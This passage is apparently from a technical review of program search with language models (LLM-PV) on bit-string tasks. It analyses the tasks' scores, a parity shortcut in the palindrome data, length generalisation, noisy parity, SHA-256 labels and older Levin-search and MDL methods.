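|---|---|---|---|---|---|
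| 10101010, transformer from scratch | 91.4 | 82.8 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 51.5 |
| 10101010, fine-tuned model | 74.6 | 72.0 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 61.5 |
| 10101010, LLM-PV | 100 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 00111111, transformer from scratch | 97.5 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 74.5 | 55.1 |
| 00111111, fine-tuned model | 69.4 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 59.4 |
| 00111111, LLM-PV | 100 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Palindromes, transformer from scratch | 62.7 | 56.5 | 54.8 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
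| Palindromes, fine-tuned model | 52.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| Palindromes, LLM-PV | 100 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Better training settings raised the palindrome score to 72.4% at 20 bits but left it at chance at 100.

The two versions of the paper label the patterns differently. The fine-tuning scores listed under 10101010 in the October 2025 version appear under "Pattern1" in the published version, which defines that pattern as 001111111, with nine bits instead of eight. The table above uses the earlier labels, and results from older learning methods give some reason to trust them. At 100 bits, XGBoost, random forests and support vector machines scored between 51.6% and 52.5% on Pattern2 but between 49.8% and 50.6% on Pattern1. These methods work with individual positions, which contain some information about a pattern made mostly of ones and almost none about a pattern with equal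 numbers of zeros and ones, so Pattern2 is probably the one with the run of ones.

### Why a pattern fades in longer strings

An eight-bit pattern can start at 13 places in a 20-bit string and at 93 places in a 100-bit string. In either case, a bit in the middle of the string belongs to the pattern in eight of those placements. For the pattern 00111111, a middle bit is therefore a one in about 65% of positive 20-bit strings and 49% of negative ones. At 100 bits, the figures are 52% and 49%. With 100 examples of each label, chance typically shifts the difference between two such percentages by about seven points. The 16-point difference in short strings is large enough to detect, but the three-point difference in long ones is too small to distinguish from chance.

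Adding up evidence over the whole string helps, but this signal fades too. The pattern 00111111 adds about two ones to a string. The number of ones in a random string typically varies by about two at 20 bits and by five at 100 bits. The pattern 10101010 adds no ones, but it adds three or four changes between neighbouring bits. Simple thresholds on these counts would score roughly as follows:

| Rule | 20 bits | 100 bits |
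|---|---|---|
| 00111111 is present if there are many ones | 71% | 60% |
| 10101010 is present if there are many changes | 80% | 65% |

The transformers trained from scratch did much better than these rules at 20 bits, so they must have detected more of the pattern than a count, but they did worse than the rules at 100 bits. Near misses, stretches that differ from the pattern in exactly one place, also make a sharper detector harder to learn on long strings. A random 20-bit string contains 0.4 of them on average, and a 100-bit string contains 2.9. A detector that tolerates one wrong bit is therefore useful on short strings but nearly useless on long ones, so a partly correct detector lowers the training loss less when the strings are long.

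Pretraining helped on long strings and hurt on short ones. At 100 bits, the fine-tuned models scored about as well as the counting rules, which suggests that they had learned a similar statistic. In-context learning with larger language models reached 89% on the pattern 10101010 at 20 bits and 56% at 100 bits.

Program search can find the pattern without a partial signal, because a script can list all 2,046 bit strings of one to ten bits and keep those that occur in every positive example and no negative one. A wrong eight-bit pattern occurs in only about a quarter to a third of random 100-bit strings, so it has almost no chance of occurring in all of the roughly 50 positive examples in the prompt.

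### A parity rule that passes for a palindrome test

Singhal and colleagues made each positive example, a palindrome, by mirroring a random first half. They made each negative example the same way, then flipped one bit in its first half. They wanted the negatives to closely resemble the positives, so that local statistics would not reveal the label.

This construction allows a shortcut. In a palindrome of even length, every 1 is matched by a 1 in the other half, so the number of 1s is even. Flipping one bit makes that number odd. The rule "palindrome if the number of 1s is even" therefore scores 100% on this data at 20, 30, 50 and 100 bits, although it would misclassify 1100 as a palindrome.

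Validation can't detect the mistake, because the validation examples come from the same source. A preference for short programs doesn't help either. The symmetry test `x==x[::-1]` takes ten characters in Python, and the parity rule `~sum(x)%2` takes nine, so a search in order of length would reach the parity rule first.

The perfect scores on palindromes therefore don't show that LLM-PV found the intended rule, and there is some evidence that it didn't. Singhal and colleagues mark scores from programs that are correct at every length, and they mark none of the palindrome scores, although a symmetry test would be correct at every length. The lack of marks is consistent with the parity rule, which scores about 50% at odd lengths because the middle bit has no partner.

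The 96.0% score at 25 bits has at least two possible explanations. A program that compared only 11 of the 12 mirrored pairs would score 95.8%. A correct symmetry test would score 96.2% if the researchers counted the middle bit as part of the first half, because flipping that bit leaves a palindrome, which the data would wrongly label 0.

Transformers can make little use of the shortcut, because it amounts to full parity, which the same networks failed to learn. Without it, they have to find the mirrored pairs one at a time. A 20-bit string has ten such pairs, each mismatched in about ten of 100 negative examples, while a 100-bit string has 50, each mismatched in only about two. At 100 bits, the network also has to pick out the mirrored pairs from 4,950 possible pairs of positions.

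The older methods' scores are odd for the same reason. A rule that checks k of the 50 mirrored pairs can score at most 50 + k percent, so XGBoost's 83.6% would require checking about 34 pairs, and the genetic algorithm's 87.1% about 37. Flipping a random bit leaves each position equally likely to be zero or one and neighbouring bits independent, which does not fit Singhal and colleagues' explanation that these scores come from predictive local statistics. Either these methods received additional features, or their data contained some other clue. TabPFN scored 49.4%, as expected from the data as described.

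If the negative examples were made by flipping two bits from different pairs instead of one bit, the number of ones would stay even and the parity shortcut would no longer work. Repeating the experiment with these examples would show whether the proposer can find the symmetry without that shortcut.

### Training on 10 bits and testing on 100

To test length generalisation, which means staying accurate on inputs longer than those seen in training, Singhal and colleagues trained on 200 strings of 10 bits and tested on longer ones. The first version gives these scores in percent:

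| Task and learner | 10 bits | 20 bits | 25 bits | 30 bits | 50 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, Qwen3-1.7B from scratch | 98.6 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Pattern, program search | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three-position parity, Qwen3-1.7B from scratch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 53.9 | 53.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| Three-position parity, program search | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
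| Palindromes, Qwen3-1.7B from scratch | 98.2 | 54.8 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Palindromes, program search | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 69.6 |

The network scores well on palindromes and pattern matching at 10 bits but not at longer lengths, and memorisation alone can explain the high scores. There are only 32 palindromes of 10 bits, and about 100 random positive examples include nearly all of them. A table that stored those palindromes and rejected every other string would score 97.9%. At most 12 strings of 10 bits contain a given eight-bit pattern, so a table would do even better on pattern matching. For three-position parity, 200 examples cover about 18% of the 1,024 possible strings, and a table with random guesses for the rest would score 58.9%, close to the network's 58.4%.

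A network could do well at 10 bits without learning any rule, so the test does not show that it learned a rule and failed to extend it. Training at 30 bits would be a better test, because the from-scratch transformers reached 95.2% on 00111111 at that length and could not have memorised the possible strings.

A program can look for an eight-bit pattern p by comparing x[i:i+8] with p for every i from 0 to len(x) − 8. The same code works on longer inputs because the loop's range depends on the length of x. A network that has memorised combinations of bits at positions 1 to 10 has no corresponding rule for position 60.

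More generally, Galanti contrasts code with "a fixed-dimensional parametric map", which cannot be extended. This claim is too strong for transformers, which apply the same weights at every position and accept strings of many lengths. They can still do badly on longer strings because training on 10-bit strings never corrects what they do at longer distances, or when attention averages over 100 positions instead of 10.

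Writing a rule as code doesn't guarantee that it works at other lengths either. For first-half parity on 10-bit strings, `sum(x[:5])%2` and `sum(x[:len(x)//2])%2` agree on every example, so the choice between them depends on which one the proposer tends to write. Only the second is correct at other lengths. Three-position parity avoids this problem because its hidden positions don't change with length.

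The palindrome program did not generalise to longer strings. It scored 49.2% at 25 bits and about 70% at 30, 50 and 100 bits. The parity rule would give the same score at 25 bits, but it would score 100% at the other three lengths. A symmetry test would score far above 49.2% at 25 bits. The selected program must have used some other rule that happened to work at 10 and 20 bits.

### When transformers generalise to longer inputs

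Transformers can apply some rules to strings much longer than those they were trained on. Much of the recent theory about this uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, which can express some of the functions that transformers compute. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) cite strong experimental evidence that transformers tend to generalise to longer strings on tasks that have a C-RASP program and to fail on others. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The paper works out exactly which regular languages have C-RASP programs and gives an algorithm for deciding whether a given one does.

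Small differences in a task can greatly affect how well transformers generalise to longer strings. One comparison used two languages that are recognised by machines with very similar structures. The first consists of repetitions of ab and bbaa in any order, the second of ab and aabb. Transformers were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, and their performance on strings of up to 150 differed sharply between the two languages.

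C-RASP can test whether a string has more a's than b's, and whether brackets of one kind are balanced up to a fixed depth. It can't express full parity, because counting mod 2 requires cycling between two states, which it can't do. It also can't express palindromes of every length. A C-RASP program reads from left to right, so at the middle of a string it has only a fixed number of counts to describe the first half, and a count up to 50 takes only six bits. As strings get longer, the first half soon contains more information than the counts can hold, and the program needs all of it to check the second half. For the same reason, C-RASP can't check two kinds of bracket nested to any depth.

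Pattern matching is the most promising of these tasks for a transformer. Basic C-RASP can't track which of two symbols came last, so it can't check that bits are next to each other. But a variant with operations on positions can look back a fixed number of places. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that programs in this variant have a guarantee of length generalisation for transformers with absolute position encodings, which mark each symbol's position.

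However, the guarantee assumes an idealised learner that sees longer and longer training strings, fits them perfectly, and prefers simple transformers among those that fit. Singhal and colleagues trained with AdamW on strings of a single length, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their runs. Their test doesn't show whether a transformer trained on patterns in strings of, say, 10 to 50 bits would succeed on strings of 100 bits.

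The length of the training strings can limit even an ideal learner. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can, in general, learn transformers that generalise to longer strings, because the training length this requires is uncomputable. For one restricted class of transformers the length is computable, but it can grow exponentially. The paper also notes that larger models and more data don't necessarily help.

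### Partial success on brackets and graphs

In the bracket task, called Dyck-2, each pair of bits encodes one of four symbols: an opening or closing round bracket, or an opening or closing square one. The label is 1 if all the brackets match and nest properly, as in ([]) but not ([)]. The standard program keeps a list of open brackets, adds each new opening bracket to the end, and checks that each closing bracket matches the last one on the list. The best scores in the published version, in percent, were:

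| Learner | 20 bits | 40 bits | 60 bits | 80 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer from scratch | 65.7 | 59.1 | 55.9 | 51.1 | 51.8 |
| Fine-tuned model | 64.6 | 57.9 | 53.9 | 52.8 | 52.7 |
| LLM-PV | 77.4 | 90.5 | 80.0 | 90.5 | 100 |

At 20 bits there are only ten brackets and 1,344 balanced strings, so the researchers reduced the test set to 1,000 examples.

The perfect score at 100 bits is less reliable than it looks in the main comparison. The same method scored 80% at that length in the first version, and Singhal and colleagues report that three other proposers also scored about 80%. A program that accepts every balanced string and scores 80% must accept 40% of the unbalanced ones. A program would make this kind of error if it checked only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets agree, or if it ignored the difference between round and square brackets. Several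 proposers reached similar scores, so they may have stopped at the same partial rule.

The proposer can surely write the standard program for balanced brackets, so the hard part may be recognising the brackets. The data contain only bits, and the four two-bit codes can be assigned to the four symbols in 24 ways. A script could try the standard program with every assignment, but the proposer first has to guess that the bits encode brackets. As in the shifted primality task, a familiar algorithm is much harder to use when the input hides that it applies.

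LLM-PV also fell short of 100% accuracy on CycleCount, where the label depends on the number of connected components in a graph (groups of points linked to each other but not to the rest). It scored 96.9%, against 65.7% for the best fine-tuned model and 54.7% for the best transformer trained from scratch. Standard algorithms count components exactly, so the selected program was probably an approximation or mishandled some inputs. A program with a 3.1% error rate has about a 4% chance of getting all 100 validation examples right, so there would usually have been at least one validation error to show that the search hadn't found an exact rule.

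## The limits of program search: hashes, noisy labels and ordinary data

LLM-PV did no better than guessing on one of the thirteen tasks. In that task, Singhal and colleagues labelled each 100-bit string with the parity of its SHA-256 digest. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic hash function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit digest so thoroughly that changing one input bit changes about half of the digest's bits.

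LLM-PV scored 50.1% with GPT-5-Thinking and 50.3% with Gemini-3.1-Pro, both with tools. Transformers trained from scratch or fine-tuned scored between 49.7% and 51.2%. XGBoost, random forests, support vector machines and TabPFN all scored within one percentage point of 50%.

In a blog post about the paper, one of its authors attributes the failure to the target's lack of short-program structure and calls it an information-theoretic constraint. But the target does have a short program. If s is the string in bytes, the Python expression

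`bin(int(hashlib.sha256(s).hexdigest(),16)).count("1")%2`

computes the label. With the line that imports the library, this takes 70 characters, less than a quarter of the length of a compact Miller–Rabin test. The length bound applies to it as to any other program, and guarantees an error below 4% at 10,000 examples. In LLM-PV, the 100 validation examples would be enough to confirm it, since an unrelated program would match all of them about once in 10^30 tries. The data therefore contain enough information, and the difficulty lies in finding the program.

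### Known functions and secret keys

A proposer that tried hash functions could easily find the right one. It would have to guess how the researchers turned the bits into bytes, because hashing the text "0110" gives a different digest from hashing the same four bits packed into one byte. But a script could try 20 hash functions with 20 encodings each, and test every digest bit and the overall parity as the label. That makes about 100,000 candidates, and the chance that any wrong one fits all 100 examples is about 10^(−25). As with the shifted primality task, the proposer apparently didn't come up with the idea. Singhal and colleagues published no reasoning trace for the hash, so we don't know whether GPT-5-Thinking tried any hash functions.

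The cryptographic difficulty is unavoidable only when the function contains a secret. A pseudorandom function family is a set of functions, one for each value of a secret key, whose outputs no efficient procedure can distinguish from random bits without the key. An efficient learner that predicted these outputs better than chance could distinguish them from random bits, so no such learner can exist, whether it adjusts weights or writes programs. SHA-256 has no key, so a learner can succeed by knowing the algorithm.

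Suppose the researchers had put a secret key in front of each string before hashing it. The program would be only slightly longer, and 200 examples would still determine a key of 128 bits. If SHA-256 is as strong as its designers intended, however, a learner can do little better than try every key. A wrong key fails after two examples on average, so at a million hashes a second the search would take this long:

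| Length of the key | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 2 seconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 25 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^25 years |

### Partial credit

A nearly correct program for the hash scores no better than chance. If it leaves out one of the 256 digest bits, it gets the label right only when that bit is 0, which is half the time. On most of the other tasks, partly correct programs score above chance, and this helps guide the search. On primality, each small divisor tested raises the score, so a proposer can detect that remainders matter long before it proposes a test for primes.

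In the cellular-automaton parity task, a proposer can identify the right features before it has the right formula. The parity of the number of "01" boundaries matches the label only half the time, because the label also depends on the last bit. But if a script groups the examples by boundary count and last bit, every group has a single label. A 100-bit string usually has between 20 and 30 boundaries, so 100 examples fall into about 20 groups of around five, and random labels would almost never agree within every group.

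With hidden parities, too, a formula that uses only some of the right positions does no better than chance, so its accuracy can't guide a search towards the rest. The genetic algorithm depended on such guidance. It evolved formulas built from "not", "and", "or" and exclusive-or, favouring small ones with high training accuracy. A parity over three positions takes only two exclusive-ors, yet the algorithm scored 47.0% on three hidden positions and 54.0% on ten. This scatter around 50% suggests a test set smaller than 10,000. LLM-PV solved both tasks because elimination mod 2 computes the positions without needing partly correct guesses. The designers of SHA-256 tried to rule out any such algebraic shortcut.

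Partial credit is easier to arrange for an output with several parts than for a yes-or-no label, which can only be right or wrong. Bhat's program-learning method scores each object in a program's output separately, so a program that gets two of three objects right scores higher than one that gets only one right.

Without partial credit or a shortcut, the cost of the search depends on how likely the proposer is to write the right program unprompted. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, prove a version of the length bound in which this probability replaces length. If a language model gives a program probability p before seeing the data, and the program agrees with the target on m random inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

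[ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

The number of examples therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of blind proposals grows with 1/p itself. With δ = 0.01, the costs are:

| Probability p of the right program | Examples for an error of at most 10% | Proposals for an even chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 115 | 700 |
| One in a million | 184 | 700,000 |
| One in a trillion | 322 | 700 billion |

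Two hundred examples can thus be plenty for confirming an unfamiliar rule while five proposals are almost certain to miss it.

### Wrong labels

Parity avoids this search cost only as long as the labels are correct. Elimination adds equations together, and a sum of labels is wrong whenever an odd number of them are wrong. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2018), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, whose result dates from the early 2000s, give the exact rate. If each label is wrong with probability η, a sum of s labels is right with probability

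1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2.

With 100 unknowns, elimination typically expresses each one as a sum of about 50 examples. The middle column below gives the chance that such a sum is right:

| Labels that are wrong | A sum of 50 labels is right | Draws of 100 examples until one has no wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% | 3 |
| 5% | 50.3% | 170 |
| 10% | 50.0007% | 38,000 |
| 25% | 50.0000% | 3 trillion |

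At 5% noise, elimination returns an almost random set of about 50 positions. A proposer given this result could easily rule out parity.

The last column suggests a remedy for light noise. If more examples are available, a script can repeatedly draw 100 of them, solve the equations, and check the solution on the rest until it draws a clean batch. At 5% noise, this takes seconds.

A similar trick would work on the ten-position task even with the 100 examples in LLM-PV's prompt, about five of which would be mislabelled. The script would pick 65 examples and 65 positions at random and assume that those examples are labelled correctly and that the other positions are irrelevant. Both assumptions hold about once in 22,000 tries, so the search would take roughly a minute. The script could identify the right solution because that solution uses only ten positions and matches about 95 of the 100 labels.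 So light noise would not make the task infeasible at this size, but the proposer would have to try a parity and allow for wrong labels.

Noisy parity gets harder with heavier noise and longer strings. Mao (2026) reports in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* that researchers widely conjecture the problem to be hard even when the share of wrong labels, η, shrinks like 1/√n as the string length n grows. The best known running times at low noise are exponential in ηn, and the number of draws in the table grows the same way. No known algorithm takes polynomial time, and a hardness proof in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that none exists. According to Mao, cryptographers have used the hardness of a variant in which each example involves only a few bits to build public-key encryption and pseudorandom generators.

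Noise only modestly raises the number of examples an unlimited search would need. At 5% noise, the right parity matches 95% of the labels, while every wrong one still matches about half. Two hundred examples are then enough to pick the right one out of all 2^100 parities, and at 25% noise fewer than 1,000 are enough. But checking 2^100 parities at a billion a second would take 4 × 10^13 years. If the parity depends on ten hidden positions, checking all 17 trillion possible sets of ten at the same rate would take about five hours.

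### The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm

The best-known improvement on exhaustive search adds together only a few examples at a time. Elimination has few examples to choose from, so it adds about 50 of them to isolate one position. A learner with millions of examples can look for small groups whose inputs cancel in almost every position.

The algorithm cuts each string into blocks and groups the examples by their last block. Within each group it picks one example and adds it to all the others, which turns their last block into zeros. For instance, 0111 and 1011 both end in the block 11, and their sum is 1100. The algorithm then repeats this with the second-last block, and so on until only the first block can contain ones. Each round doubles the number of original examples in a sum.

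For 100 bits, five blocks of 20 bits are a reasonable choice. The algorithm starts with 5 × 2^20, or about 5.2 million, examples and loses at most 2^20 in each of four rounds. Every string that remains is a sum of 16 originals. There is about a 63% chance that one of them is 1 followed by 99 zeros, and its label, if correct, shows whether the first position belongs to the hidden set. At 5% noise, that label is right 59% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a sum of 50 originals. Repeating the procedure with new examples and taking a majority vote determines whether the first position belongs to the set. Shifting the strings allows the same test for the other positions.

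Larger blocks would shorten the sums but need more examples to fill the groups. With the best balance, both the running time and the number of examples are 2^(O(n/log n)). Exhaustive search takes about 2^n steps but only on the order of n examples. The algorithm therefore needs too many examples to help a learner that has only 200. Blum and colleagues used the small reduction in running time to give the first class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn from noisy labels but no statistical query learner can.

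Noise harms gradient training much less, as Barak and colleagues showed in runs with nearly half of the labels flipped, although those networks had a steady supply of new examples. Part of LLM-PV's advantage on parity therefore depends on correct labels.

### Programs inferred from wrong examples

Singhal and colleagues used clean labels in all their rule-learning tasks, so they did not test how LLM-PV handles label errors. The validation step should cope with moderate noise, because with 5% of labels wrong, the right parity would still score about 95% on the validation examples and a wrong one about 50%. The proposal step is more vulnerable, because the model must not discard a failed hypothesis that may be nearly right.

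Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, tested the effect of wrong examples in a related setting, learning programs that transform text. Their system chooses the program with the fewest errors on the examples and breaks ties by simplicity. If the examples are "Ada Lovelace → Ada" and "Grace Hopper → Grace", the rule is to return the first word. Changing the second output to "Hopper" makes "return the second word" equally accurate, and the system may choose it.

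Si and Zhang changed one carefully chosen output in each of eight hand-picked tasks, and accuracy on new inputs fell from 100% to zero. Random typos had this effect in 10.3% of cases, and random changes of a similar size did so in 16.7%. A small check with language models on 20 tasks showed the same pattern. Si and Zhang also tried splitting the examples into groups, inferring a program from each and taking a vote. This restored accuracy on artificial tasks, but on public benchmark tasks an attacker who knew the groups still reduced it to zero.

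They explain the fragility by the margin, which is the number of examples on which the right program and its closest rival disagree. To make the rival fit as well, an attacker has to change the labels on about half of those examples. With only a handful of examples, the margin can be one. On ten-position parity with 100 examples, even the closest of the 17 trillion rivals typically disagrees with the true rule on 14 or 15. An attacker would therefore have to change about seven labels, and random errors would rarely favour any one rival so strongly. A few wrong labels usually leave the true rule as the best fit, although the fast method for solving parity can't tolerate them.

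### Ordinary tables

Most practical data have noisy labels and no short exact rule. Singhal and colleagues ran LLM-PV on five public tables, with 100 training and 100 validation examples each. They multiplied every column by a random number and added another, so that the proposer would not recognise the data. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Data set | LLM-PV | TabPFN | Random forest | XGBoost |
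|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 75.8 | 77.7 | 74.2 | 71.4 |
| Secondary Mushroom | 72.2 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 66.1 |
| CDC Diabetes | 71.1 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 68.6 |
| HTRU2 (pulsar signals) | 92.3 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Chess endgames | 92.3 | 93.1 | 88.1 | 93.1 |
| Average | 80.7 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 78.1 |

LLM-PV had the highest score only on the mushroom data, but it was never far behind, which is respectable for a method restricted to concise functions. Its lead elsewhere depended heavily on the tasks. Here, the random rescaling removed most of the opportunity to use outside knowledge, such as which income level or blood pressure usually matters, and LLM-PV's large advantage disappeared.

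LLM-PV's score of 75.8% on Adult Income is hard to interpret. About 76% of the people in the original test set are in the lower income group, so a program that always predicted that group would match it. But the support vector machine scored only 52.8%, which suggests that the researchers balanced the two groups, in which case 75.8% reflects real learning.

Of the five tables, the chess table is the closest to the rule-learning tasks. Its labels record whether White can win, which the position fully determines. But the rule is neither short nor familiar, and a single decision tree did best, with 94.1%.

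### Programs far from familiar code

Singhal and colleagues expect LLM-PV to do worse as target programs get longer, combine more parts, or fit the proposer's prior less well. They did not vary these properties separately. Within their experiment, familiarity predicts success better than length does. LLM-PV found a primality test of several hundred characters but not the 70-character hash program, and adding 47, which takes only three more characters, was enough to prevent an exact solution.

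Other benchmarks suggest that language models rely on familiarity with the problem. In *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?*, fine-tuned models did well mainly on problems close to their fine-tuning data. CodeARC, a benchmark from 2025, lets a model choose inputs and see what a hidden Python function returns for them. According to Chan and Cotterell, the CodeARC paper reported limited success for language-model agents working this way.

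Chan and Cotterell improved on the CodeARC agent by choosing inputs more carefully. Their method samples many programs from a language model, weights them by probability, and queries the input whose output should best distinguish between the programs that fit the answers so far. This raised accuracy for most of the models they tested, by up to 22 percentage points, and in some settings needed 10.5 fewer examples. If the target has a prior probability of one in a million and each answer provides at least one bit of information, 19 queries are enough to put most of the probability on one group of equivalent programs.

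However, it may be the wrong group. Chan and Cotterell prove that the idealised method returns a wrong program exactly when one with a higher prior probability than the right program fits every answer received. In their experiments, the language model's poorly calibrated probabilities limited accuracy. Better questions reduce only the number of examples needed, so they would not help with the hash unless the right program was already among the samples.

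Examples can even stop a model from writing a program it could otherwise write. *FindStatBench* (2026) tests 2,329 tasks from combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging objects. Each task comes with a mathematical description and up to five examples, and the model has to write a Python function without running any code. On several classical constructions with well-known names, models wrote perfect programs from the description alone. When the prompt also contained five examples, accuracy on hidden cases fell almost to zero, and the programs failed even on those examples.

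## Program search without a pretrained language model

Researchers were learning short programs from a handful of examples long before they could use a language model to generate candidates. In *Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1995), Schmidhuber searched for programs that write the weights of a neural network, and he used the method again in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997). The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A list of 100 ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a list of 100 unrelated numbers needs a program about as long as the list.

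### Three examples for a hundred weights

The network had 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output, the weighted sum of the inputs. In the first task, the correct output was the number of ones, so every weight should be 1. In the second, it was the sum of the positions of the ones, so weight i should equal i. The learner got three examples of each task.

The candidate programs ran on a small virtual machine with 13 instructions. Schmidhuber based the search on Levin's universal search, which limits running time as well as length. In phase i, a program of length l may run for up to 2^i × 2^(−l) steps, so each extra unit of length halves its time limit. The limit doubles with each phase. Because every program has a time limit, one that never stops can't hold up the others.

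Schmidhuber drew programs at random. Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated both tasks with a version that tries programs in order. On the counting task, the search found the program 1, 0, 2, 0 after 74 runs. The first pair means "output the contents of address 0" and the second means "jump to address 0". Address 0 contains a 1, the code for the output instruction, so the program outputs its own first symbol until all the weights are filled. On the position task, the search tried 16,733 programs before finding one of eight numbers that repeatedly adds 1 to a memory cell and outputs the result. With a slightly different output instruction, the shortest solution had nine numbers, and the search tried 69,349 programs to find it.

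The original search probably tried more programs. cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, another re-implementation, estimates between 100,000 and a million for the counting task. Piepenbrock and Brugman made their search smaller by limiting working memory to ten cells instead of 1,000.

Three examples are enough because each label is a number. A random 100-bit string has any particular number of ones at most 8% of the time, so a program whose outputs are unrelated to the labels would match all three counts at most about once in 2,000 tries. For sums of positions, it would match all three about once in 400 million tries.

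Neither re-implementation included a gradient baseline, but we can calculate one for the counting task. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error converges to the smallest weights that fit the training examples. Suppose there are three typical training strings, each with 50 ones, and any two of them both have ones at 25 positions. The fitted weight at each position is half the number of training strings that have a one there. These weights give exactly 50 for all three training strings, but only about 37.5 for a new string with 50 ones.

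Gradient descent would succeed if the designer tied all 100 weights to one adjustable number, since a single example would then determine that number. The program search did better because it looked among regular lists of weights, and gradient descent can do the same if someone builds the regularity in. In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber later replaced the program's instructions with frequency coefficients, so a few numbers describe a regular pattern of weights.

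### Full parity in five instructions

Full parity is hardly more difficult than counting for such a search. cybertronai's version looks for a program that reads the string directly, on a machine with eight instructions. In about a second, it finds a five-instruction program that counts the 1s: push 0, mark the start of a loop, read a bit, add it, and repeat. If the machine had exclusive-or instead of addition, the same loop would compute full parity. Three yes-or-no labels would not be enough to find it, because they contain less information than counts. But there are only about 300,000 programs of up to six instructions, so 30 labels would almost certainly rule out an accidental fit.

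So the only task that GPT-5-Thinking solved without tools doesn't need a language model, given a suitable programming language. Whoever chooses eight instructions that suit the task does most of the search in advance. In Python, the shortest expression for full parity is one of 7 × 10^16 strings of eight characters, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than two years.

The 1997 abstract limits its claims to "certain toy problems where it is computationally feasible". The target weights in both tasks follow a pattern that a loop can print, whereas ten randomly chosen positions would not.

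### Charging a network for its own description

Minimum description length (MDL) applies the same preference to networks without requiring a program that prints them. It chooses the network G that minimises

|G| + |D:G|,

where |G| is the number of bits needed to describe the network and |D:G| is the number needed to describe the data with the network's help. A symbol costs −log₂ p bits if the network gave it probability p, so a symbol with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a symbol with probability 1/8 costs three.

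Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote each weight as a fraction and counted the digits of its numerator and denominator toward the network's description length. In this code, 2/5 takes 13 bits and 413/1000 takes 41, though the two weights are nearly equal. The more precise weight reduces the total description length only if it shortens the description of the data by more than 28 bits.

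This score changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. Each run kept 125,000 networks, divided into 250 groups. The algorithm repeatedly picked two networks from a group and replaced the worse-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other. A mutation could change a weight or an activation function, or add or remove a unit or connection. Over 25,000 generations, that is about three billion networks, far more than the number of programs in Schmidhuber's toy problems.

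Most of the tasks were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The networks read a string one symbol at a time and predicted the next. Lan and colleagues compared them with 84 configurations of ordinary recurrent networks trained by gradients, and reported the best of each kind on the test set:

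| Task | Training examples | MDL network | Best gradient-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 500 | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 500 | 100% | 98.9% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 500 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Balanced brackets, one kind | 500 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Balanced brackets, two kinds | 20,000 | 99.3% | 89.0% |
| Adding binary numbers | 100 | 100% | 74.9% |

The 99.8% scores are what a network would get without counting. Accuracy on the first four tasks covers only the symbols that the rule fully determines. In aⁿbⁿ, these are the first a, every b after the first, and the end of the string. The test strings had about 500 b's on average, so a network that always predicts another b misses one predictable symbol in about 500. The same calculation reproduces the baseline's scores on the other three counting languages.

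The MDL networks are small enough to check by hand. The one for aⁿbⁿ has a single hidden unit, whose value goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. Lan and colleagues proved that this network gives the correct probabilities for every n, to within one in a million. Their proof for the network that handles one kind of bracket is weaker. It never allows an illegal symbol, but the probability it gives to another opening bracket falls as open brackets accumulate, to about 11% when ten are open, whereas the true probability is always 30%.

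### The failure on two kinds of bracket

With two kinds of bracket, a network also has to track the order in which they were opened. Lan and colleagues built a 23-unit network by hand that stores the open brackets as one number in base 3. Each opening bracket multiplies the number by 3, then adds 2 if it is round or 1 if it is square. Starting from 0, "([" gives 7. A closing bracket divides the number by 3 and drops the remainder.

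The evolutionary search did not find this hand-built network or an equally good one, even with twice as many candidates. Its best network had a total description of 148,497 bits, compared with 147,804 for the hand-built one. The objective correctly ranked the hand-built network higher, so the failure was in the search. Lan and colleagues suggest that a stack (a memory that returns the latest item first) may be useful only once it is complete, so partly built versions would not lead the search towards it.

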